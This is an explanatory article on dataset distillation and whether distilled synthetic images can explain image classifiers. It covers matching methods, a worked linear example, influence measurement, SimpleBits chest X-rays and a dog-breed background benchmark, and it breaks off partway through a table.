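# Distilled Images as Explanations of Image Classifiers

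## How a large training set is condensed into a few synthetic images

Dataset distillation, which some researchers call dataset condensation, is a machine-learning technique that replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one, so that a model trained on the small set performs much like one trained on the large set. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An optimisation procedure directly adjusts the pixels of the synthetic pictures, called distilled images, to make them effective for training. The resulting images need not resemble anything in the original set. Knowledge distillation is a different technique that trains one model on another model's outputs.

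Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced the idea and the name in *Dataset Distillation* (2018). They condensed MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into ten images, one for each digit. A small neural network recognised 13% of test digits before training, little better than guessing, and 94% after a few training steps on the ten images. It reaches about 99% when trained on all 60,000.

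The ten images worked only for networks that started from one particular set of initial weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These weights are normally drawn at random. For networks with fresh random weights, Wang and colleagues needed 100 images to reach about 80% accuracy, and simply using the average of the real images of each digit came close, at 77%. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as planes, cars and frogs. There, 100 distilled images brought a network with fixed initial weights to 54% and networks with random ones to 37%, compared with about 80% for full training.

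Later methods have largely removed this condition for MNIST. *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) reached 91.7% accuracy with one synthetic image per class and random initial weights. Training on one randomly chosen real image per class gave 64.9%, and training on the full data gave 99.6%. *UDD* (2024) raised the accuracy with one synthetic image per class to 95.6%.

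Distilled images appeal to anyone who wants to understand a classifier because they replace 60,000 pictures, too many for a person to study, with ten. If ten images are enough to train the classifier to recognize digits, they must contain the information it needs in some form. Whether a person can read that information depends on how the images are made.

### The two-level problem

Write $T$ for the real training set, $S$ for the distilled set and $\theta$ for the weights of the model. The loss $\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)$ is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, averaged over $T$, and $\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)$ is the same average over $S$. In the form that Zhao and colleagues give, dataset distillation is the problem

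$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S}\ \mathcal{L}_{T}(\theta_{S})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta_{S}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{S}(\theta).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit the distilled set. The left-hand part adjusts the distilled set until the model with those weights does well on the real data. The experimenter fixes the size of $S$ beforehand, usually as a number of images per class. In most early methods, the experimenter also fixes the labels, giving each image a hard label that names one class. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, optimise the labels as well, using soft labels that give a probability to every class.

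The formula does not take into account whether people can make sense of an image. An experimenter who wants natural-looking images has to add a regulariser, an extra constraint that favours smooth or realistic pixels, and this may reduce accuracy.

The problem is hard because $\theta_S$ is the outcome of a whole training run, so deciding whether a pixel should be lighter or darker requires knowing how that change would alter the trained model. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the solutions into four families, using a common taxonomy from a 2023 survey by Sachdeva and McAuley.

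The original approach differentiates through training. Suppose training consists of a single step, $\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_S$ is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The new weights are then an explicit function of the synthetic pixels, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the real-data loss $\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_1)$ with respect to every pixel. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. With more training steps, the derivatives must be computed back through all of them, so memory and computing time grow with the length of training, but the method optimizes the real objective directly rather than a proxy.

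Gradient matching, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gives up on the outcome of training and compares directions. At any given weights, the real data push the model one way and the synthetic data push it another. The procedure adjusts the synthetic images to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{S}(\theta_t),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{T}(\theta_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over training steps (its upper limit is a count of steps, not the dataset), the expectation over random initial weights, and $D$ adds up one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients for each output unit in each layer. After each adjustment the network trains a little further on the synthetic set, and the comparison starts again from the new weights. No derivative has to pass back through earlier steps. The method is still slow: Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation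 with Distribution Matching*, put the cost of a set with 50 images per class at 500,000 passes of network training on the synthetic set, on top of 50,000 updates of the images themselves.

Distribution matching, which that paper introduced, leaves training out altogether. A network $\psi$ with random, untrained weights turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features. For each class the procedure brings the average features of the synthetic images close to the average features of the real ones:

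$$\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\Big\|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\psi(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\psi(s)\Big\|^{2}.$$

It does this over many random networks, and produced 500 CIFAR-10 images about 45 times faster than the best gradient-matching method at the time. The two methods are more similar than they look. Zhao and Bilen show that, in a network's last layer, the gradient for a class is a weighted average of features, with larger weights for pictures the network currently gets wrong, whereas distribution matching weights all pictures equally. The difference matters for explanation because the formula above doesn't involve a trained classifier. Images made this way summarise the data, and bear at most indirectly on what a particular classifier came to rely on.

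Trajectory matching answers a weakness in the matching of single steps: small mismatches add up when a model trains on the distilled set for many steps. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, first train many networks on the real data and save their weights after every pass. They then start a new network from one of these saved points, $\theta^{*}_{t}$, train it for $N$ steps on the synthetic images, and compare where it arrives, $\hat\theta_{t+N}$, with where the real data had taken the original network after a much larger number of steps $M$:

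$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^{*}_{t+M}\|^{2}}{\|\theta^{*}_{t}-\theta^{*}_{t+M}\|^{2}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means that the synthetic images took the network exactly to the target, and a ratio of 1 means that the network ended as far from the target as it began. The method then adjusts the pixels to lower the ratio. On CIFAR-10 it reached 46.3% accuracy with one image per class and 71.6% with 50, compared with 84.8% for the full data. In 2020, gradient matching had reached 28.3% and 53.9% with the same numbers of images.

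Gradient, distribution and trajectory matching all optimise a proxy, so a synthetic set can score well on the proxy and still train a mediocre model. *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (2026) describes a basic trade-off between keeping the problem computationally solvable and staying faithful to the final model. More recent work has mostly focused on scaling to larger datasets. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) surveys methods that separate the two levels of the problem, or use generative models, to condense ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

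### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a model with two input features and no hidden layers outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and training on a large dataset gives it the weights (2, 1). A change in the first feature then moves the output twice as far as the same change in the second. Training on a single synthetic point can produce the same weights.

A fresh model starts with weights (0, 0) and is trained on the single point $x=(0.4,\,0.2)$ with target $y=1$, using the least-squares loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$. The gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, so every step adds a multiple of $x$ to the weights. Because the weights start at zero, they always have the form $w=cx$. Training converges when the prediction equals the target, so $c\,(x\cdot x)=1$. Here $x\cdot x=0.16+0.04=0.2$, so $c=5$ and the final weights are (2, 1).

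The synthetic point is parallel to the weight vector, since the first coordinate of each is twice the second. If the two coordinates were pixels, the brighter pixel would have the larger weight, and a reader could correctly treat the distilled image as a picture of what the model uses, provided that both features vary over a similar range.

Izzo and Zou (2023) proved in *A Theoretical Study of Dataset Distillation* that for generalised linear models, which include the model in this example, a single synthetic point can recover the full-data model exactly, however large the original dataset. For linear classifiers with several classes, Chen, Huang and Weng (2024) proved in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* that one point per class is enough, and in general necessary. If the weight matrix $W$ has full rank and training uses no penalty on large weights,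 the labels $Y$ and the weights determine the inputs uniquely as $X=W^{+}Y$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. For weights (2, 1) and target 1, the formula gives (2, 1)/5, which is (0.4, 0.2) again. With several classes, the images are mixtures of the weights of different classes rather than copies of them, but the relation between images and weights is still exact.

This result depends on the model's initial weights. If the fresh model starts at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), training has to supply only the difference between (1, 0) and (2, 1), which is (1, 1). The one point with target 1 that does so is (1/3, 1/3). As an explanation, this point wrongly suggests that both features count equally. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the 2018 experiment. The images that Wang and colleagues made for one fixed set of initial weights often looked like random noise, because they encoded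 those weights along with the digits. Images made to work for many random sets of initial weights showed recognisable features of their classes.

With a second synthetic point, the inputs can be even less informative about the model. A linear model trained on (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 1 ends up with the weights (2, 1). So does a model trained on (1, 1) with target 3 and (1, −1) with target 1, although the two training sets share no inputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) can also produce any other linear model with two features. Changing only the targets, to −7 and 4, gives the weights (−7, 4), so all the information that identifies the model is in the targets. Wang and colleagues used this construction in their analysis of linear regression. They had one synthetic input for each feature, used the same inputs for every dataset, and wrote the solution into the targets. Chen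 and colleagues generalise this to show that, for a linear classifier of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, any 784 linearly independent images will work if the labels are right.

Hard labels help only partly. If both targets are fixed at 1, the two points must lie on the line $2x_1+x_2=1$. Together they determine the line and hence the weights, so the inputs again contain that information. But (0, 1) lies on the line, and on its own it would suggest that only the second feature matters. Another point on the line, (1, −1), would suggest that the second feature counts against the answer. Chen and colleagues also prove that when there are more synthetic points than classes, infinitely many sets reproduce the same linear model. They illustrate this with two sets of 500 images for MNIST, one built to lie close to real digits and the other built from random noise. Both sets give the same classifier,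 so the look of a distilled image can depend on a choice by the experimenter that has no effect on the model.

Neural networks are not linear, and much less theory exists for them. In the most relevant work, *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations*, Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026) study two-layer networks on tasks where the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, $r$ out of $d$. They prove that distillation writes these directions into the synthetic data, which then need storage of order $r^2d+L$ (up to logarithmic factors), where $L$ is the width of the network. They also point out that, for real images, accuracy with 500 distilled images is lower when the pictures really vary along more dimensions. Estimates of that number are about 13 for MNIST, 19 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 26 for CIFAR-10, and the accuracies are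 roughly 98%, 82% and 54%.

The proof assumes that the inputs are random noise and that the hidden pattern lies only in the rule linking inputs to answers, whereas photographs themselves have structure. It shows that the distilled data contain the relevant directions, but not that a person could pick them out by looking at the images.

### Three questions and two models

Researchers have hoped to learn from distilled images which features a model uses, why it got a particular prediction wrong, and which training data was harmful. An image that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for the others.

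Questions about features concern how a model behaves in general, such as whether a dog-breed classifier relies on the dog or on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature, such as the background, that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A distilled image full of grass hints that the classifier may rely on the background. To confirm this, one would change the background in real photographs and see whether the predictions change.

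A distilled set is usually made from the whole training set, before anyone has picked out a picture that the classifier got wrong. To explain that failure, the experimenter needs some way to connect the picture to the distilled set. The harm comes from real training items, such as mislabelled photographs, but each distilled image is synthetic, and its pixels depend jointly on thousands of training items. To attribute the failure to a particular photograph, the experimenter has to trace the synthetic image back to it, or remove the photograph and train again.

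It also matters which model the explanation is about. One candidate is the distilled-data model, which is trained only on the distilled set of synthetic images. Whatever it learned about digits or dogs came from those images and their labels, together with the network's design, initial weights and training procedure. An explanation of this model in terms of the distilled set can be complete, at least in principle.

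The other candidate is the full-data model, which is trained on all the real data and is normally the one people use and want to understand. It was not trained on the distilled images, so for this model they are a proxy whose faithfulness has to be shown. There is some reason to expect them to be faithful. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that two networks of the same design with similar weights compute similar functions, and trajectory matching directly optimizes for similar weights. But the match is approximate, and the accuracy gap is large. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, trajectory matching gave 46.3% accuracy, against 84.8% for the full data. The full-data model is therefore right and the distilled-data model wrong on at least 38% of the test images, so the full-data model must have learned something relevant to those images that could not be learned from the ten distilled ones with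 this method.

Equal accuracy would not show that a model trained on distilled images behaves like one trained on the real data, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on a fifth of all pictures. A stricter test is to compare their predictions picture by picture. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that models trained on distilled data behave most like models trained on real data whose training stopped early. Wang and colleagues had claimed less for the method in 2018 than some of its later users. They said they were interested in the properties of the training data "rather than a specific trained model".

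### Influence, and why a small set makes it measurable

Looking at a distilled image is one way to study it. Another is to take it away and see what changes. The influence of a training item on a test image is the change in the model's loss on that test image when the item is left out of training. For a distilled image $x_d$ and a test image $x_t$, Yang and colleagues define it as

$$I(x_d\to x_t)=\mathcal{L}(x_t;\hat\theta_{-x_d})-\mathcal{L}(x_t;\hat\theta),$$

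where $\hat\theta$ are the weights after training on the whole distilled set and $\hat\theta_{-x_d}$ the weights after training on everything except $x_d$. A positive value means that the loss rises without the image, so the image was helping. A negative value means that it was doing harm.

The direct way to measure a training item's effect on the loss is leave-one-out retraining: remove the item, train again from the start, measure the loss, and repeat for every other item. This takes too much computation for ordinary datasets. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, would need 50,000 further training runs. To avoid this, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses an approximation from statistics. It estimates from the curvature of the loss how the weights would shift if one item counted slightly less, without any retraining. The estimates closely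 matched real retraining for a simple linear classifier of MNIST digits, but Yang and colleagues note that later studies found them fragile in other settings. Estimating which training items are responsible for a given behaviour of a model is called training data attribution, and much of its difficulty comes from the computation that exact answers require. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still describes leave-one-out retraining as typically infeasible.

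A distilled set is small enough that researchers can measure each image's influence by retraining without it. With ten images per class, CIFAR-10 shrinks to 100 images, so this takes 101 training runs: one with the full distilled set and one without each image. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a run lasts 300 steps, so all 101 take about 30,000 steps. That is about as many as 150 passes over the real training data, and takes an afternoon. With one image per class, there are only eleven runs, so it is practical to repeat them all with different random initial weights and average the results, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation between runs for the effect of an image.

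Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a training item's influence, even when computed exactly, depends on what one measures (the loss, or the score of one class), what one does to the item (remove it, or give it more weight) and how the model trains afterwards. In their tests on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, changing one of these choices could change the ranking of training items by exact influence.

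The influence of a distilled image also depends on the rest of the set, as the two-feature model shows. Suppose the test point is (1, 1) with correct answer 3, and the model is retrained from zero weights each time. In the set made of (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 1, removing the first point gives weights (0, 1), a prediction of 1 and a loss of 2. Removing the second gives weights (2, 0), a prediction of 2 and a loss of 0.5. The loss with both points present is zero, so the influences are 2 and 0.5. In the other set, (1, 1) with target 3 and (1, −1) with target 1, the first point has an influence of 4.5 and the second has an influence of exactly zero, even though training can't reach the weights (2, 1) without it. Both sets produce the same model, but the influences differ because they measure what each point adds to the rest of its set, which can't be determined from the finished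 model alone.

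## Chest X-rays: condensed images that show known medical signs

Distilled images made by gradient matching alone are hard to read by eye because they contain a lot of fine, busy pattern. In *When Less Is More*, Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) added a regulariser that removes as much detail as it can while keeping the images useful for training. They applied this method, SimpleBits, to digits, to everyday photographs and to chest X-rays, for which radiologists already know how the classes differ.

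### Measuring simplicity in bits

To simplify images automatically, the procedure needs a numerical measure of simplicity. SimpleBits takes it from a generative model $G$, a network that has learned from a large collection of images to assign a probability $p_G(x)$ to any image $x$. In information theory, the most efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an item of probability $p$, so a probable image needs few bits and an improbable one needs many. Dividing by $d$, the number of values that make up the image, gives the bits per dimension:

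$$\mathrm{bpd}(x)=\frac{-\log_2 p_G(x)}{d}.$$

A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has three values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,072. Uncompressed, it takes up 24,576 bits at 8 bits per value. If the model assigns it 2 bits per dimension, an ideal code based on that model would need 6,144 bits.

These experiments used Glow, a generative model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs of all kinds. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so Glow assigns a high probability to smooth images, even ones that resemble nothing in the collection. This is a known problem when generative models are used to detect unusual images, because a strange but simple image can pass as normal. SimpleBits uses this tendency to measure visual complexity. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the scores of two other generative models also followed visual complexity, and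 that CIFAR-10 images with fewer bits per dimension made smaller PNG files.

SimpleBits adds this measure to the gradient-matching loss. If $T_c$ and $S_c$ are the real and synthetic images of class $c$, the combined loss is

$$\sum_{c} D\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{T_c}(\theta),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{S_c}(\theta)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{s\in S}-\log p_G(s).$$

The first part keeps the images useful for training, and the second part is small when they are simple. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$, the weight on the second part. With $\lambda=0$ the method is plain gradient matching, and with a very large $\lambda$ the images would end up black and useless for training. For values in between, removing a detail lowers the total if $\lambda$ times the decrease in the second part is larger than the increase in the first.

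### Simpler images, similar accuracy

Schirrmeister and colleagues distilled MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a range of values for $\lambda$, and trained networks on each distilled set. The images became much smoother as the bits per dimension fell, while accuracy stayed close to that of plain gradient matching. The networks therefore didn't need the fine patterns in the unsimplified images to reach that accuracy.

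They measured the saving in a further test, where a network learned three collections of digits one after another: SVHN, MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits). A network trained this way normally forgets the earlier collections, so at each new stage it also trained on distilled sets of the previous ones. With ordinary distilled sets, its final average accuracy across all three collections was 95.4%, or 96.0% with knowledge distillation. Simplified sets with about a ninth as many bits per dimension gave similar accuracy. Without any distilled sets, accuracy was far lower.

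Simplifying a distilled set without losing accuracy is a modest achievement when that accuracy is low. In 2020, gradient matching with one image per class produced only a poor classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. A simplified set that does equally well shows that a poor classifier doesn't need fine detail, but not whether a good one does.

Another version of SimpleBits suggests that a good classifier does need the details that simplification removes. It keeps the full number of training images, and a second network simplifies each of them while the classifier trains. With normal training, the classifier reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Stronger simplification reduced accuracy, and more so on CIFAR-10 than on the simpler datasets. The two versions differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that the full-data model uses details that a classifier couldn't learn from ten distilled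 images anyway, so removing them from the distilled images doesn't reduce accuracy. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest that distillation may already favour less complex features, because the distilled images came out smoother than the individually simplified ones.

### Fluid on the lung and the size of the chest

The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays and 227,835 written reports from a hospital in Boston. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), the labels in the version that Schirrmeister and colleagues used came from software that searched the reports for mentions of common conditions. They distilled the collection for two separate tasks, detecting pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and telling male patients from female ones.

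In both tasks, the distilled images of the two classes look almost the same, so Schirrmeister and colleagues overlaid them in different colours. Colour appears wherever the two images differ. For pleural effusion, the overlay is green at the bottom of the lung, where the image for patients with fluid is whiter. For male and female patients, it is red around the lungs, because the lungs in the female image are slightly smaller.

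Both differences agree with textbook radiology. Fluid blocks more X-rays than air does, so it appears white, and in an upright patient it collects at the bottom. Women have smaller lungs than men on average. The loss doesn't refer to anatomy, and Glow was trained on everyday photographs, so the signs can only have come from the X-rays and their labels. Gradient matching could easily have produced two images whose differences made no sense, so these recognisable signs count in the method's favour.

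But Schirrmeister and colleagues knew what to look for. Any two images differ in many places, and someone who expects fluid at the bottom of the lung will pay most attention to a difference there. They read the overlays themselves, without a radiologist or a reader who didn't know the condition. They also report no accuracy for networks trained on the distilled X-rays, so it is unclear whether these images can train a useful classifier.

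A simpler possible explanation is that the distilled images show average differences between groups of patients. The average of real X-rays with effusion would probably be whiter at the bottom of the lung than the average of those without, and the average woman's X-ray would probably have smaller lungs than the average man's. Averaging doesn't involve a classifier, so these differences would come from the patients. To argue that the distilled images reveal what a classifier has learned, one would need to find something in them that the averages lack, and Schirrmeister and colleagues did not make that comparison. The comparison matters because, in the 2018 experiments on MNIST with random initial weights, average digits trained a network almost as well as distilled ones did.

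Studies of other classifiers support the SimpleBits reading for effusion. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) used counterfactual explanations, which alter a real X-ray until the classifier changes its answer. This comes closer to testing the model, because the answer depends on the alteration. When the answer changed to pleural effusion, the altered X-ray showed a blocked pleural recess, the space at the edge of the lung where fluid gathers. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) describes the changes in words, and its top five concepts for effusion included increased opacity in the lower lungs. Radiologists in that study listed the features they rely on for each disease, and the researchers measured how much the two lists overlapped. A similar list from radiologists, written before anyone looked at the distilled images, would have made the SimpleBits reading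 much more convincing.

The evidence on lung size is less favourable. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, a 2021 study of healthy adults, trained a network that separated men from women almost perfectly. Heat maps of the regions that most affected its predictions highlighted the breast shadow and the lower neck. This makes it doubtful that lung size is the main feature such classifiers use, although the study involved a different network and different people, and heat maps are poorly suited to showing the effect of something as spread out as lung size. A distilled pair that differs in lung size may show a true difference between men and women that has little effect on the model's predictions.

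Altering real X-rays could help decide. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) cropped out the lower two fifths of every X-ray to test whether breast tissue explained why classifiers diagnosed disease less accurately in one sex. The gap remained, so breast tissue did not explain it. The same crop would show how well a classifier can tell men from women without the breast region, although it would also remove the lower part of the lungs. Rescaling only the lungs would be a better test but harder to carry out.

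*CheXplaining in Style* also reports a finding that would not be in a textbook. In one X-ray altered to change the classifier's prediction of an enlarged heart, a pacemaker appeared. The classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. That association is real and often useful, but a pacemaker is not an enlarged heart. Neither SimpleBits X-ray task produced a similar surprise, so the results don't indicate whether distilled images would expose a shortcut that nobody suspected.

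The labels are a further weakness. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) discards MIMIC-CXR's labels as noisy and unreliable and assigns new ones with radiologists' guidance. Scattered errors would make the white area fainter without moving it. But if the errors follow a pattern, a distilled image will contain that pattern along with the disease.

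### What the simplicity term can delete

A white area at the bottom of the lung and a change in lung size are large, smooth features, which take few bits to encode. Other signs of disease are much finer. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* that medical classes may differ only in subtle variations of texture or density, or in small local abnormalities. The number of bits Glow needs to encode such a texture depends on how unusual it would be in everyday photographs, not on its medical importance.

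Suppose that a fine texture adds 300 to $-\log p_G$, and that removing it would raise the matching loss by 0.02. With $\lambda=0.0001$, removing the texture lowers the weighted penalty by 0.03, so the total loss falls and the optimization removes it. With $\lambda=0.00005$, the penalty would fall by only 0.015, so the texture stays. The real data and the classifier's gradients are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the first image would wrongly conclude that the texture did not matter to the classifier.

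The risk is greatest when two features carry the same information, because losing one of them then barely affects the match. In an experiment with simplified full training sets, for example, Schirrmeister and colleagues drew horizontal or vertical stripes over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a classifier to tell the two directions apart. The simplified images kept only the tips of the vertical stripes, which are enough to solve the task because an image without them must have horizontal stripes. But a classifier trained on the original images could be using any part of the stripes, in either direction, or several of these features at once.

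In the same series, SimpleBits worked as intended on images to which irrelevant material had been deliberately added. When its designers placed a picture of clothing next to each digit and asked for the digit, the simplified images lost the clothing and kept the digit. The method also removed random noise laid over the digits and most of a photograph blended into them. These tests show that SimpleBits can discard irrelevant material, which is easier than keeping everything that a classifier uses.

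Leaving out the simplicity term would not necessarily help a human reader. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) notes that people can't perceive subtle differences in very finely detailed parts of an image, which is why JPEG compression can discard them unnoticed. A fine texture might therefore remain in the unsimplified X-rays without a person being able to see it. A computer could find it by comparing the unsimplified pair with the simplified pair and listing the differences between classes that appear only in the unsimplified pair. Researchers could then filter equally fine detail out of real X-rays and check whether the full-data model's predictions change. Schirrmeister and colleagues mention this kind of filtering as an existing technique and cite *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) as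 an example.

### Later work on distilled medical images

Most later research on distilling medical images has had other goals. The medical studies in the 2025 survey by Liu and Du examine whether distillation works on medical data, how to keep it stable and how to protect patients' privacy. *High-Order Progressive Trajectory Matching for Medical Image Dataset Distillation* (Dong, Bian and colleagues, 2025) aims to let hospitals share distilled sets instead of patients' scans. An unreadable image can be an advantage for this purpose. *MedForge* (2025) describes the blurring of the original images' distinctive visual characteristics as a benefit of distillation, because less information about patients can leak.

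Du and colleagues come closest to the missing test. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make small synthetic sets of chest X-rays, retinal scans and blood cell images. They propose a blinded review in which specialists would see real and synthetic images in random order, without knowing which were which. The specialists would judge whether each image was plausible and what it showed, and the researchers would then compare their answers with the intended labels. Du and colleagues have not yet carried out the review, but it is feasible. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit (2025) had three radiologists pick out synthetic X-rays from pairs and rate whether X-rays matched their labels, though the synthetic images came from ordinary image generators, not distillation.

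A classifier might learn little from distilled images even if radiologists recognised the right disease in every one. Du and colleagues compared two sets of synthetic blood-cell images, each with 50 per class. In one set, the classifier that had guided the generator assigned 94.2% of the images to their intended class, and a network trained on the set reached 69.75% accuracy. In the other, only 74.0% of the images passed the same check, but the network reached 93.76%.

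## Dog breeds and backgrounds: comparing what four vision models rely on

The distilled X-rays matched radiology textbooks, but nobody checked whether a classifier relied on the signs in them. Such a check is easier when the training pictures contain a known shortcut, because accuracy on pictures without the shortcut shows how much a classifier depends on it. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, used four vision models to distil a benchmark with such a shortcut, in which every breed of dog has its own background. The images distilled with the model that performed best on new backgrounds showed recognisable dogs, while those from the model that performed worst showed little but background.

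### Linear Gradient Matching

The methods described so far distil images for a network that starts from random weights. Many image classifiers now start instead from a large, already trained network called the backbone. Its weights stay fixed, and the only new part is a linear probe, a single linear layer that turns the backbone's features into a score for each class. Cazenavette and colleagues used four backbones of similar size, none of which needed class labels for training. DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 learned from pictures alone, CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and EVA-02 learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

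Their method, Linear Gradient Matching, makes images for training the probe. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of features that the backbone computes from an image $x$, and $W$ for the weights of the probe, a table with one row for each of $C$ classes. Each step of the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Fill $W$ with new random numbers.
2. Pass a batch of real images and the synthetic images through the backbone and the probe, and compute the two classification losses, $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{syn}}$.
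3. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to $W$ alone.
4. Measure how far apart the two gradients point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=1-\cos\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right).$$

5. Differentiate this number back through the probe and the backbone to the synthetic pixels, adjust them to lower it, and discard $W$.

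The procedure repeats this 5,000 times. It compares gradients for one layer and always uses an untrained probe, whereas the original gradient matching method compared gradients for every layer and trained the network a little between comparisons.

With DINO-v2, a probe trained on one synthetic image per class reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, compared with 83.0% for a probe trained on the full dataset. Much of that accuracy comes from the backbone, since training on one randomly chosen photograph per class already gave 50.3%, and training on the photograph closest to each class average gave 69.5%. Still, the gap of 8 percentage points between the full-data and distilled-data models is far smaller than the gap with trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 at one image per class, so this distilled set is a closer substitute for the real data.

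### Why distilled images lie at the edge of their class

The gradient for a single image shows what the method matches. The probe computes the scores $z=W\phi(x)$ and turns them into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the right class is $c$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The score $z_k$ is row $k$ of $W$ multiplied by $\phi(x)$, so its derivative with respect to that row is $\phi(x)^{\top}$. The chain rule gives

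$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=(p-y)\,\phi(x)^{\top}.$$

Each row of the gradient is therefore the same list of features, $\phi(x)$, multiplied by the probe's error for that row's class. If there are three classes and the probe gives each a probability of one third, an image of the first class adds $-\tfrac23\phi(x)$ to the first row and $+\tfrac13\phi(x)$ to each of the others.

Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out what this adds up to over a batch with equally many images of each class. An untrained probe gives every class a probability of about $1/C$, so the gradient for row $c$ is approximately

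$$\frac{C-1}{C^{2}}\left(\bar\phi_{\text{other classes}}-\bar\phi_{c}\right),$$

where the bars stand for averages. To check the approximation, they replaced the random probes with a single fixed one, and then with the formula itself. Average accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, changed by less than one percentage point for every backbone.

Linear Gradient Matching thus makes the differences between synthetic images point the same way as the differences between class averages. No image has exactly average features, because every image has peculiarities of its own. But the cosine ignores length, so exaggerating what sets a class apart makes an image's peculiarities matter less.

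Suppose two classes have average features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their synthetic images have features $(k,\,0.5)$ and $(-k,\,-0.5)$, where the 0.5 is a peculiarity that the procedure can't remove. The cosine between the real and synthetic gradients is then $k/\sqrt{k^2+0.25}$. This is 0.894 at $k=1$, where the distinguishing feature is as strong as in the class averages, and 0.986 at $k=3$. The procedure therefore favours images in which the distinguishing feature is much stronger than in a typical picture.

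Real distilled images behave this way. When Cazenavette and colleagues plotted the DINO-v2 features of ten kinds of fruit, the distilled images mostly lay at the edge of their class's cluster or outside it. They suggested that the images concentrate highly discriminative features. Xia and colleagues saw the same pattern with 20 classes of ImageNet-100.

A distilled image of this kind exaggerates how a class differs from the other classes in the same dataset, so it would look different if those other classes changed. It depends only on the labelled pictures and how the backbone encodes them, not on any trained probe. A full-data probe trains until it stops improving, and its later steps give more weight to the pictures it still gets wrong. It may therefore end up relying on features other than those that separate the class averages.

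### The Spawrious test

Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark, contains images of four dog breeds. In the version Cazenavette and colleagues describe, each breed appears against one background in training and a different one at test time.

| Breed | Background in training | Background at test time | Breed that had this background in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Forest | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Corgi | Desert | Forest | Bulldog |
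| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |

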